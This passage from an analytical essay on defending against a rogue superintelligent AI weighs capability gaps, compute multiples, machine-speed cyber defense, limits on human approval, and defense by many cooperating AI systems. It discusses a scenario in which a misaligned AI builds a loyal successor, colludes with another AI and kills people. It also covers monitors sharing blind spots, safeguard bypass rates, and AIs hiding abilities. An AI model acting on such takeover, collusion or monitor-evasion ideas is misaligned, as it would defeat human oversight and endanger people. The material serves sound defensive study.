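Self-improvement would probably shorten T during the contest. If ability doubled once in the first three months of a six-month lag and three times in the next three, the gap would be 2^4, or 16, instead of 4. If it doubled every week, the gap after six months would be 2^26, or about 67 million, which no share of the world's chips could offset. One commenter on *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* says that people who expect a fast takeoff worry much less about the second superintelligence, because the first will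 already have destroyed or saved the world. Another replies that even a jump from the level of John von Neumann to superintelligence in six months could leave enough time to win a war. Whether six months is enough depends on how many doublings the jump involves and on who has the newer AI when the war starts.

### How fast ability grows and how far apart models are

Nobody can measure T for a superintelligence, but *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured something like it for AI research. It gave 20 models eight research problems. Each model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent, the same one every time, ran them on a single chip for up to 40 hours. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, used the chip 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human on each problem.

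This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The uncertainty range for the recent doubling time is 1.7 to 5 months, so with k = 5 and a six-month lag, the defender might need 11 to 58 times the rogue AI's computing power. The quality of the models' final answers, regardless of how much chip time they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months. At that rate, a defender six months behind would need less than 7 times the rogue AI's computing power.

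Which rate applies probably depends on the kind of contest. Efficiency matters more in a chase across computer networks, where both sides are short of time, and final quality matters more for defenses that people build in advance. But neither rate was measured in a contest. Designing experiments is different from hunting an AI that hides, and Jaffe and Sherburn's problems come with quick, reliable scores that a hunter would not have. When they withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the two models they tested lost about half or more of their measured efficiency, although four problems are too few to be sure.

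Hacking is closer to what a defender would face. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), puts two leading open-weight models of 2026 four to seven months behind the closed ones. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research found that the length of hacking task AI can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models also trail by 5.7 months. That lag is exactly one doubling, so with k = 5 a defender using the open model would need ten times the computing power.

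If a rogue AI escaped from a leading company, most of the world would have to defend itself with models about this far behind. The gap could easily be larger, because these comparisons use released or announced models, and a rogue AI might be one its developer was still testing.

### Whether quantity can replace quality

The weakest part of the model is its assumption that 20 times as many chips do 20 times as much useful work. In the Lyptus study, giving GPT-5.3 Codex five times as much text to think and work with raised the length of task it could complete from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That 3.4-fold increase is less than proportional, but it still equals about ten months of progress at Lyptus's rate. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, think longer between experiments, it became 1.38 times as efficient and cost 53 percent more. That gain equals about 1.4 months of progress,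 although their margin of error includes no gain.

In both cases, the benefit grew roughly as spending to the power 0.76. If that held in general, the defender in the table's first row would need about 50 times the rogue AI's computing power instead of 20, and the one in the last row about 2,000 times instead of 320. Two results are too few to establish a general rule, and returns could fall off faster at larger multiples.

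Extra chips also can't always replace extra time. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that more chips let researchers try more ideas at once, but researchers still need more time to use one result to choose the next experiment. The research problems may also overstate the benefit of making more attempts. None of the 540 solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a wholly new component, so the models were mostly tuning and combining known methods, which more attempts are likely to improve.

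Chess can directly test how far resources offset skill, because the stronger player can start without a piece. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a match in which the chess engine Leela started most games without a rook. Its opponents in those games ranged from strong club players to international masters, and each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Leela played fast on a home computer, with up to 12 games going at once, and still won 18 of the 31 rook games, drew 8 and lost 5. The project estimates that a player rated about 2,400 would break even with an extra rook, and one rated about 2,600 with an extra knight. It values a rook at about one pawn more than a knight in these games, so at this level a pawn makes up for roughly 200 rating points.

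The handicap helps people much less in fast games. Giving up a rook, with three minutes each plus two seconds a move, Leela beat players from the world's top 50 by 39 wins to 9, with 11 draws. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, lost such a match 9.5 to 4.5 (Kaufman, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). In a challenge last March where Leela gave up its queen for only a knight, just one grandmaster, Jeffery Xiong, finished ahead of it, by 20 to 14 (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess*, 2026).

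Azulay's claim that he could beat Stockfish without its queen offers limited reassurance, because Leela's developers train it specially for handicap games. In fast games, a person with an extra queen must be nearly as strong as an international master to break even against it. But the results also show that a large enough material advantage can make up for weaker play, and that it helps more when the weaker side has time to think, which a rogue AI would try to prevent.

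Chess can make us underestimate or overestimate how far behind a defending AI could be. Nobody can give a master twenty queens, so we can learn little from these games about what a twentyfold advantage is worth. The players in Leela's challenge also found draws fairly easy to get, and a draw might be enough for a defender that only needs to survive. But both chess players can see the whole board and take turns to move, while a rogue AI can hide and act many times before anyone responds. Xiong also lost on his first day and came back to win, but people might not get a second attempt against a superintelligence.

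### Giving defenders a head start

If defenders are five months ahead of the attackers and ability doubles every three months, the gap in the model becomes 2^(−5/3), or about 0.3. With k = 5, they need 1.6 times the attackers' computing power, compared with 5 times if the two sides are level.

Anthropic tried to create such a lead in April 2026. It had built Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit serious software flaws by itself, and it expected such abilities to spread soon. It withheld the model from general release and, through Project Glasswing, gave access to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software. In June it invited about 150 more, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

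The lead lasted about five months. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), a post from Anthropic, that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself. Anyone can download the model, and simple techniques got around its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their tests.

Defenders used the time to find many flaws, but fixing them went much more slowly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports more than 10,000 serious flaws found in the partners' software by late May. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain, and had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write the fixes.

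Fixes still lag behind discoveries. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that of the 37,966 flaws Anthropic had reported by November, only 217 were recorded as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. VulnCheck sells security services, and its count probably misses some repairs, since maintainers can fix a flaw without announcing it. Organizations that control their own code did much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser, and companies using another Anthropic tool fixed more than 2,100 in three weeks.

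The security expert Bruce Schneier questions whether there was ever much of a lead. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do and criticizes Anthropic for not releasing details. If he is right, attackers with other models could already have found many of the same flaws.

A published fix can help an attacker who is behind, because it reveals where the flaw is and the attacker needs less skill to find it. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. For six releases, the model turned these fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at about $1,000 each. The defenders' lead is therefore the attackers' lag minus the time it takes to write a fix and install it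 on people's machines. If attackers are five months behind and patching takes six months, defenders have no lead. Automated patching could shorten the wait, but someone still has to trust the fix and install it.

Giving defenders early access to new models helps against attackers who have to wait for a comparable model, and against rogue AI built from older ones. It doesn't help if the newest model is itself misaligned, because the company would be giving defenders the AI they need protection from. They would have to use an earlier model they trusted more, which would be less capable than the one they were defending against.

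### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. The company finds evidence that its best AI, Agent-4, is misaligned, while a Chinese competitor is close behind. A committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story has a different ending for each decision.

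In the race ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 running. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, which earns people's trust and gains control of much of the economy and the military. The successor makes a deal with China's AI, which is also misaligned, and in 2030 the AI they create together kills almost everyone with engineered diseases. In the slowdown ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down, and OpenBrain goes back to weaker models whose reasoning people can read. The government gives OpenBrain the chips of other American companies, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent. OpenBrain then builds an aligned superintelligence strong enough to reach a settlement with the misaligned Chinese one.

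The slowdown ending of AI 2027 relies on extra chips to make up for lost time. Suppose OpenBrain ends up with five times its competitor's computing power and defense is no harder than attack. Its AI can then be log2(5), or about 2.3, doublings in ability behind and still defend successfully. If ability doubles every three months, that is a lag of about seven months. But at the point where the story splits, Agent-4 is making about a year of ordinary progress in AI methods every week. If a year of ordinary progress is one doubling, the extra chips make up for little more than two weeks.

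Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied in July 2025 that AI 2027 makes the leading AI vastly more powerful while leaving everyone else's defenses about where they are now. In the scenario's race ending, AI cures most diseases before it kills people. Buterin argues that a world with that much technology could also have air filters, ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs, and sensors that detect a new virus at once. If the strongest AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to install this equipment in buildings. He also expects careful, AI-checked software to favor defenders in the long run, and thinks people could use their own AI systems to guard against manipulation.

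In the model, Buterin's argument is about k rather than g. Each halving of k lets the defender fall another T months behind. If preparation cut k from 5 to 0.5, the defender could be ten months further behind when ability doubles every three months, but only about three months further behind when it doubles every month. Buterin's argument is therefore much stronger for a slow takeoff, and he expects AI to develop more slowly than it does in the scenario.

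Buterin's argument also depends on someone other than the leading AI being in charge of the defenses. In the race ending, people don't know that their AI is misaligned, so they might well ask it to design the filters and run the sensors. Buterin recognizes this problem, and his case depends on local authorities keeping control of their own physical security. Those authorities would still have to install the defenses in time. Glasswing's partners had a capable AI and about five months, and open-source maintainers still couldn't keep up with the repairs, which involved only software. Fitting filters and lamps in the world's buildings would also take factories, electricians and the owners' consent.

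## Defense at machine speed and the removal of human decisions

A defending AI as capable as its opponent can still act too late if it has to wait for permission. Many computer attacks already finish before anyone could approve a response, and as attackers get faster, defenders have more reason to let machines act before a person approves. Most of the evidence about this pressure comes from cybersecurity because it is the one field where AI defense is widely used.

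### Four levels of human involvement

Suppose an attacker takes over an employee's laptop and starts copying the passwords stored on it. Security software notices at once, and cutting the laptop off from the network would end the attack. People could take part in that decision in four ways:

- Approval: the software does nothing until a person agrees.
- Veto: the software announces what it is about to do, and does it unless a person objects in time.
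- Rules set beforehand: people decide in advance which signs trigger which actions, and review the results afterward.
- No human decision: an AI chooses its own actions, including ones nobody listed, without anyone's consent.

How soon the attacker moves to another machine determines which of these options works. In *Machine Speed is a lie*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins (2026) cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that this took 29 minutes on average in 2025 and 27 seconds in the fastest case. The table assumes that approval takes 40 minutes and the veto period lasts 10 minutes.

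| Level | Attacker moves on after 29 minutes | Attacker moves on after 27 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Too late | Too late |
| Veto | In time | Too late |
| Rules set beforehand | In time | In time |
| No human decision | In time | In time |

A veto period of 20 seconds would be short enough to stop the fastest attacker, but nobody could investigate an alert in that time. Vetoes also become less useful when announcements are frequent. At 300 an hour, an analyst has 12 seconds for each. A company that keeps speeding up its responses will therefore end up relying on rules in practice, even if an analyst is still watching the screen.

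Giving up the human decision altogether gains nothing in this example, because the rule already stops both attackers. It helps only when attackers do things the rules don't cover, which AI attackers are more likely to do. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) lists rapid changes to failed requests among the signs of an attack by AI agents. ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's new name for AI of any kind.) If people need a day to write a new rule and the attacker needs a minute to change its method, the rules will always be out of date. The obvious remedy is to let the defending AI decide for itself.

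### How fast attacks and responses are

One of the few official figures on attack speed comes from an FBI alert about ARTEX, a program that lets AI agents carry out break-ins with little human direction. Its developer released it in July 2026 for authorized security testing, and criminals soon adopted it. According to the alert, reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), some intrusions went from initial targeting to high-level access in under three hours. This covers more of the attack than CrowdStrike's 29-minute figure, which starts only once the attacker is inside. ARTEX generates conspicuous network activity that may well set off alarms, but it leaves defenders little time to coordinate.

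Responses are often much slower. Hutchins describes a process in which an analyst checks the alert and declares an incident, other departments discuss what to do, and someone then does it. This can take days. Speeding up only the first step achieves little. If carrying out the response takes 30 minutes, an attacker who needs 29 still succeeds, even when an AI checks the alert instantly.

Joe Slowik of the security company Dataminr argues that defenders should use AI throughout their work because attacks are so fast. He told a conference in June that "human-only solutions are doomed to fail" (Palmer, 2026, *Cybersecurity Teams Which Don't Leverage AI are "Doomed to Fail"*). But he still expects people to make the decisions, with AI gathering the information they need. That would shorten the wait for human approval but not remove it.

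### A contest with no human decisions

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has run a large test of cyber defense without human intervention. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in 2025, seven of the original 42 teams entered systems that had to find and fix security flaws in real open-source software. The systems ran for about 143 hours on 53 projects, and their makers could not intervene (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for using AI models. The organizers had planted 63 flaws in the software. Systems earned points for demonstrating a flaw and more for fixing it, and late submissions could lose half their points.

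Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and fixed 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes. They also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these flaws and 11 fixes, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws and 12 fixes.

DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per task, but judging a single bug report could count as a task. The teams spent $359,000 in total, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they fixed. The cost per flaw is that high partly because several teams often fixed the same flaw.

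Many of the failures were mundane. The second- and third-place systems stopped working partway through, and another crashed after producing more than 1,200 demonstrations of one flaw. With people in charge, someone would have restarted them. Zhang and colleagues found that simple existing tools could handle about half of the planted flaws, and that a system applying them reliably would have finished in the top three.

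Wrong patches are a more serious problem, because automatic checks don't always catch them. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI tools the planted flaws and had people review every patch that passed the automatic tests. The reviewers rejected 38 percent of one tool's patches and 46 percent of the other's. Some patches hid a crash without fixing its cause, and one made an image program draw the wrong colors at the edges. Among the finalists, 84 percent of the winner's patches were correct, compared with 32 and 23 percent for two other teams.

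The two simpler tools used an AI model from early 2025, and current models are much better. But the human review took two person-weeks for 110 patches, or about 45 minutes each, roughly as long as the finalists took to submit a patch. A defender who wants people to check every patch must either employ many reviewers or let patches wait for review.

The contest also had no live attacker, so it is weak evidence about how AI would do against an opponent that fights back, though it is good evidence that AI can help prepare for attacks quickly and cheaply.

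### Hutchins's case against fighting AI with AI

Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, thinks that companies selling AI defense misdescribe the problem. Decades ago, attacks that used no AI were already too fast for people to respond to. In 1988 the Morris worm infected about a tenth of the internet within a day. In 2003 SQL Slammer doubled its number of victims every 8.5 seconds, a rate at which one infected machine becomes 100,000 in under two and a half minutes.

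Hutchins proposes defenses that are in place before an attack begins, so that its speed doesn't matter. Windows can keep passwords where the rest of the system can't read them, so an attacker who controls the laptop can't copy them. Companies can give every machine a different administrator password and stop laptops from connecting to one another. Hutchins would also have ordinary security software disconnect a machine at once when it detects signs of an attack that are rarely false alarms. He argues that this is safe to automate because staff can always reconnect a laptop after a false alarm, whereas they can't undo a ransomware attack.

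He expects AI that reacts to attacks to lose, because an attacking AI only has to reach its goal, while a defending AI has to work out where the attacker is, what it has taken and how to remove it, without breaking the law or interrupting services that people need.

The weakest part of his case is the claim that AI-run attacks are still "extremely rare". flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* accepts his advice but objects that he trusts CrowdStrike's attack times while dismissing the same report's figure for the rise in AI-assisted attacks. It also mentions an amateur who used commercial AI models to break into at least fourteen companies. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that by early December the US cybersecurity agency had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.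 His advice still holds even if such attacks are more common than he claims, because a laptop with no readable passwords is equally useless to a human attacker and an AI.

It is less clear that Hutchins's advice would work against an attacker that invents new methods. He says AI merely automates techniques that people have already documented. In his view, even an attacker that exploits an unknown flaw lands on a network that the defenders control, and then has to take further steps that they can detect. If it needs eight more steps and defenders have an independent 50 percent chance of noticing each one, it gets through unnoticed only 0.4 percent of the time. But if it chooses steps that resemble no known attack, and defenders notice each only 10 percent of the time, that rises to 43 percent.

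A superintelligence would probably choose such steps. Measures that recognize known attacks would lose much of their value, while measures that remove what the attacker needs would remain more useful. A password that nobody stored can't leak, and a machine with no network connection is hard to reach however inventive the attacker is. The sealed-off area in Windows is in between, because it is also software and may have flaws.

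Hutchins's argument also poses a problem for people who want an AI to hunt a rogue one. He guesses that if attackers adopt sophisticated AI on a large scale, "all bets are going to be off" for security teams that rely on AI to react. If so, an equally capable defending AI would do more good by strengthening systems beforehand than by responding once an attack has begun.

### What can go wrong without people

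Automated systems can amplify one another's effects even when each does roughly what its owner designed it to do, as happened in US markets on May 6, 2010. An investment company's program began selling about $4.1 billion worth of stock-index futures, which are bets on the future level of the market. It sold faster when trading volume rose, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. US share indexes, already down that day, fell by another 5 or 6 percent within minutes, and a few shares briefly traded for a penny.

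The futures exchange's computers then automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. After this "flash crash", regulators introduced circuit breakers for individual shares. At first these paused trading for five minutes whenever a price moved 10 percent within five minutes. But on August 24, 2015, more than 1,200 of these pauses made some funds very hard to price.

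Defending AIs could get into a similar loop. If one company's AI cuts its connection to a supplier, the supplier's AI might mistake the sudden silence for an attack and cut its own connections, which could set off the same reaction at other companies. A pause is a less reliable remedy here than on an exchange, which controls all the trading in its contracts, because a rogue AI would keep working while the defenders paused. It might also trigger the automatic defenses on purpose, by making a hospital's computers look infected so that the hospital's software disconnects them.

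Defending at speed can also cause failures, because hurried repairs can introduce new faults. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and several US agencies, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. AP's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that the Trump administration saw no sign of an attack or of a link between the incidents. But organizations are racing to patch flaws that AI has found, and the director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such patching.

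The series of outages also had causes other than haste. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a defect in a network fix that it had started installing over the summer. Whittaker (2026), in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, blames decades of neglected maintenance and underinvestment.

An older case illustrates the danger of a defense that nobody can overrule. In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. The company withdrew it within about 80 minutes, but customers could not delay or block that kind of update. CrowdStrike has since released such updates in stages and given customers more control over them.

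A mistake could last longer when an AI chooses its own actions, because the AI might not recognize the mistake. In the 2026 security tests, Claude Mythos 5 explained away most of the evidence that it was attacking real systems. The right to overrule an AI is also of little use to people who can't follow what it is doing. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within 5 to 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

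### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI leaders argued in public about handing over much larger decisions to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that some Anthropic employees believe people will, and in many cases should, safely give authority to superintelligent AI. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people have good reason to drive less once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers.

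Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, speaking about decisions on which people's lives depend, Amodei said "we really want to turn it over" to AI, though he added that society would need time to adapt. The same month he said that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be "needed for the defense of democracy" if adversaries deployed them first, which applies the argument for machine-speed defense to war. But he also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

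Rival executives disagreed, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" and said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." His colleague Dean Ball described the expectation of a handover as "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", though not everyone who expects one welcomes it.

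Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He said he opposes letting AI govern people but often favors letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, agreed with Amodei. Axios stood by its reporting.

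Both sides publicly reject government by AI while selling products that take over more and more tasks. All of them have commercial reasons to sound reassuring, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public only a week earlier.

Defense against a rogue AI is hard to place on either side of Amodei's line between tasks and governing. Disconnecting a laptop is a task, but shutting down a country's networks or taking over private computers is closer to governing, even if an AI does it as one step in removing an intruder. People would also cite security as the reason to give a defending AI such powers, and Amodei says security is not a good enough reason to give up self-determination. These remarks don't settle what to do if keeping people in charge means losing to a rogue AI.

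### Deciding in advance

People could keep the important decisions without slowing down every response by making those decisions beforehand. The FBI recommends a simple version of this, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). It wants basic containment, such as canceling stolen passwords and isolating machines, to run automatically and be reviewed by staff afterward, but it wants a person to approve payments. Its Countershift campaign also urges organizations to decide ahead of time who can approve actions that may interrupt critical services, according to *FBI Countershift Pushes for Faster Cyber Response* (Mboizi, 2026). One reasonable principle is to require human approval only for actions that people can't easily undo.

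Fixed responses work only against attacks that someone foresaw. People could rely less on foresight by letting a defending AI choose its own methods within fixed limits on which systems it may enter, how many machines it may disconnect and for how long. For example, a company with 20,000 machines might let its AI isolate 200 an hour without approval. A mistake could then disable only 1 percent of the machines before a person had to review it. But if a real attack reached 2,000 machines within minutes, the AI would have to stop at 200 and wait.

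Officials could prepare for emergencies by defining wider powers for the defensive AI that take effect when several officials agree and expire after a day unless renewed. They would then make the slow decision at the start of the crisis rather than before every action. This works best when the first signs of trouble are clear, and worst against a superintelligence that stays below every threshold until it is ready and then needs only minutes to act. The more seriously people take that possibility, the more power they will want to grant in advance, and the less their later approval will matter.

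A rogue AI might still trick people into shutting the defender down, but the damage would be smaller if the shutdown did not leave the network open. Engineers could set the network to fall back to its strictest fixed rules, with outside connections cut and no new programs allowed to run, until people restarted or replaced the defender. An office could probably work like that for a day, but a hospital or a power company might not manage an hour. Its managers would be under pressure to reopen the network before anyone knew whether the attacker had gone.

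## Defense by many cooperating aligned systems

A single AI powerful enough to defend everyone would also be a single target for deception, theft or misuse. Some researchers would instead divide the job among many AI systems with different owners. The systems would watch one another as well as outside threats, so a fault in one would not disable the defense and no owner would hold all the power. A rogue AI would also face far more opponents than allies, which should help if, as Barak argues, the damage it can do depends on its relative power.

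### Dividing the work and the power

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, has proposed one of the most detailed versions of this defense. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) treats advanced AI as a collection of services rather than as one mind with its own goals. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which reprints part of that report, applies this idea to large projects. Several models compete to propose plans and criticize them. People choose a plan, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems. Specialized agents then carry it out in small steps, and separate systems monitor them and report to people.

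To defend a power grid, for example, one model might propose disconnecting 40 control computers, and another might point out that six of them serve hospitals. People would then choose a revised plan, a narrow agent would disconnect the other 34, and a monitor would check that the agent had touched nothing else. The model that designed the plan would never control the grid.

Drexler thinks people can get reliable answers from these systems even if none of them is trustworthy, as long as they don't collude. Collusion is easier among a few similar systems that can communicate freely, especially if it can succeed without all of them. So he would use many systems with different training and opposing tasks, restrict their communication, and give each one only the information its task requires. He also prefers systems that treat each problem as a single decision, with no memory of earlier ones,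 because repeated interaction helps systems learn to cooperate.

Suppose a plan contains a trap, and each of 20 critics has a 10 percent chance of reporting it. If the critics act independently, the plan gets past all of them 12 percent of the time. If it has to get past only three, it succeeds 73 percent of the time. If the 20 critics are copies that always behave alike, it succeeds 90 percent of the time, the same as with one critic.

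In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, proposes that a group of democracies fund several nonprofit laboratories to build defensive AIs. The laboratories' only mission would be to defend humanity against rogue AI. They would be independent of governments, and their rules would forbid using AI for military or economic dominance. An umbrella organization would coordinate them and set safety standards. Because the laboratories would share their progress, a rogue AI that escaped from one would face several good AIs at least as capable. The other laboratories could also act as a counterweight if a member country stopped being a democracy.

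Bengio accepts premise 3, or something close to it, since he wants smarter-than-human AI to help defend against a smarter-than-human enemy. His proposal changes who owns the comparably powerful AI. Under Drexler's proposal, the systems must be capable and unable to collude, but they don't have to be individually aligned.

Bengio would keep the defensive methods secret, since a rogue AI could read anything published. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, prefer an open design for a similar network, meant mainly to defend against advanced nanotechnology weapons. Its automatic monitors would watch one another, act against any that malfunctioned, and show people private information only when an agreed warning sign appeared. Peterson and colleagues think the public would trust the network only if anyone could inspect it and all countries switched it on together. Secrecy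 makes the defenses harder for a rogue AI to study, but it also keeps outsiders from finding flaws in them or noticing that a laboratory has abused its power.

Separate owners also have reasons to expose one another's failures. A company may gain customers when a rival's AI turns out to be dangerous, and a government has reason to worry about a rogue AI in a neighboring country. A company that discloses its own failure can also prompt others to check for problems, as when Anthropic searched its own security tests after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. But an owner could also accuse a rival's harmless system to get it shut down, so a neutral party would have to check the evidence.

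### When weaker AIs have already taken the easy gains

Christiano's version needs no new institution. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's pessimism, he argues that aligned AI can reduce the danger by using up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. Free energy here means opportunities nobody has taken yet, such as computers with simple security flaws, mispriced shares and useful inventions within reach. A superintelligence that appeared today would find many of these, but after several years of slightly weaker AI, others would already have fixed the computers, made the trades and built the inventions.

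Christiano thinks Yudkowsky's scenarios leave out these earlier systems. He expects that before any AI can overpower people with nanotechnology, other AIs will either have killed people by more ordinary means or have greatly advanced human research. He also doubts that an AI could hide its abilities until it was ready to strike, because developers constantly train systems to do impressive things and so weed out any that hold back.

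How well this protects people depends on how many more flaws the newest AI can find than earlier ones could. Suppose 100 million computers have flaws that existing AIs can find, and their owners repair 99 percent of them. A slightly better AI would find flaws in the remaining million and a few others, but a much better one might find a new kind of flaw in all 100 million. The argument is therefore strongest for a gradual takeoff, which Christiano expects. He agrees with Yudkowsky that people would have very little chance of keeping control if incredibly powerful unaligned systems were already running on a server farm.

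Aligned systems can also find an opportunity without removing it. Project Glasswing's AI found software flaws far faster than maintainers fixed them, so many easy gains remained for the next attacker. Similarly, an idle chip can still be stolen after it is put to work.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

Having many defenders achieves little if they all overlook the same attack. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared mistakes in two large sets of multiple-choice answers. In one, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random picks. In the other set, with 349 models and usually more options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed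 somewhat more often, but more accurate models shared more mistakes even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to pick the best quarter of job applicants for interviews. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3 percent if the choices had been independent. If 20 security monitors each investigated the quarter of systems they found most suspicious, and their choices overlapped to a similar degree, no monitor would investigate about a fifth of the systems.

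Later work found strong correlations among newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better and compared their verdicts with trusted labels. They report how many independent judges the models are equivalent to, which is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) for n judges with an average error correlation of ρ. The table gives their results on 400 pairs of answers.

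| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth this many independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 71% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.56, even a million judges would be worth fewer than 1.8 independent ones. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) similarly proves that when every pair of models is equally correlated, adding more models need not reduce the chance of error to zero.

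More independence doesn't always mean better decisions. The three strong models alone voted slightly more accurately than the mixed group of eleven, although the mixed group did better on a second set of questions, about safety. A defender shouldn't replace good monitors with bad ones just because the bad ones make different mistakes.

The correlation of 0.56 may also be partly an artifact of wrong labels. Suppose the strong judges err independently 4 percent of the time, and 4 percent of the labels are wrong. Whenever a label is wrong, the judges who are right all appear to make the same mistake. Their measured accuracy would be about 92 percent and their correlation about 0.46, even though their real errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that extra label errors made little difference for their weaker judges, but this may not hold for strong judges, because weak judges make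 so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong labels hardly matter.

Forecasts avoid this problem because they can be checked against what happened. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions. Human forecasters' errors usually have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Any good forecasters will miss the same surprises, but this should raise the correlation among people as well as models.

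The one exception is *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), in which a Claude and a Gemini model had nearly independent errors over 62 tasks, with a correlation of 0.12. Eight other models had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another. On the forecasting questions, the Claude and Gemini models had a correlation of 0.74. Two companies' models may therefore be independent on one kind of task and not on another, so someone has to measure the correlation on the task that matters.

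### When diversity helps

AI systems from different companies can be less diverse than their brand names suggest. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about AI that writes, attacks and protects software, points out that companies train on overlapping public text, build on common base models and test against the same benchmarks. It also describes an experiment in which combining different models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. However many models there are, they can also all miss a fault in their shared instructions. For example, monitors told to look for stolen passwords may all ignore an AI that persuades an employee to hand over access.

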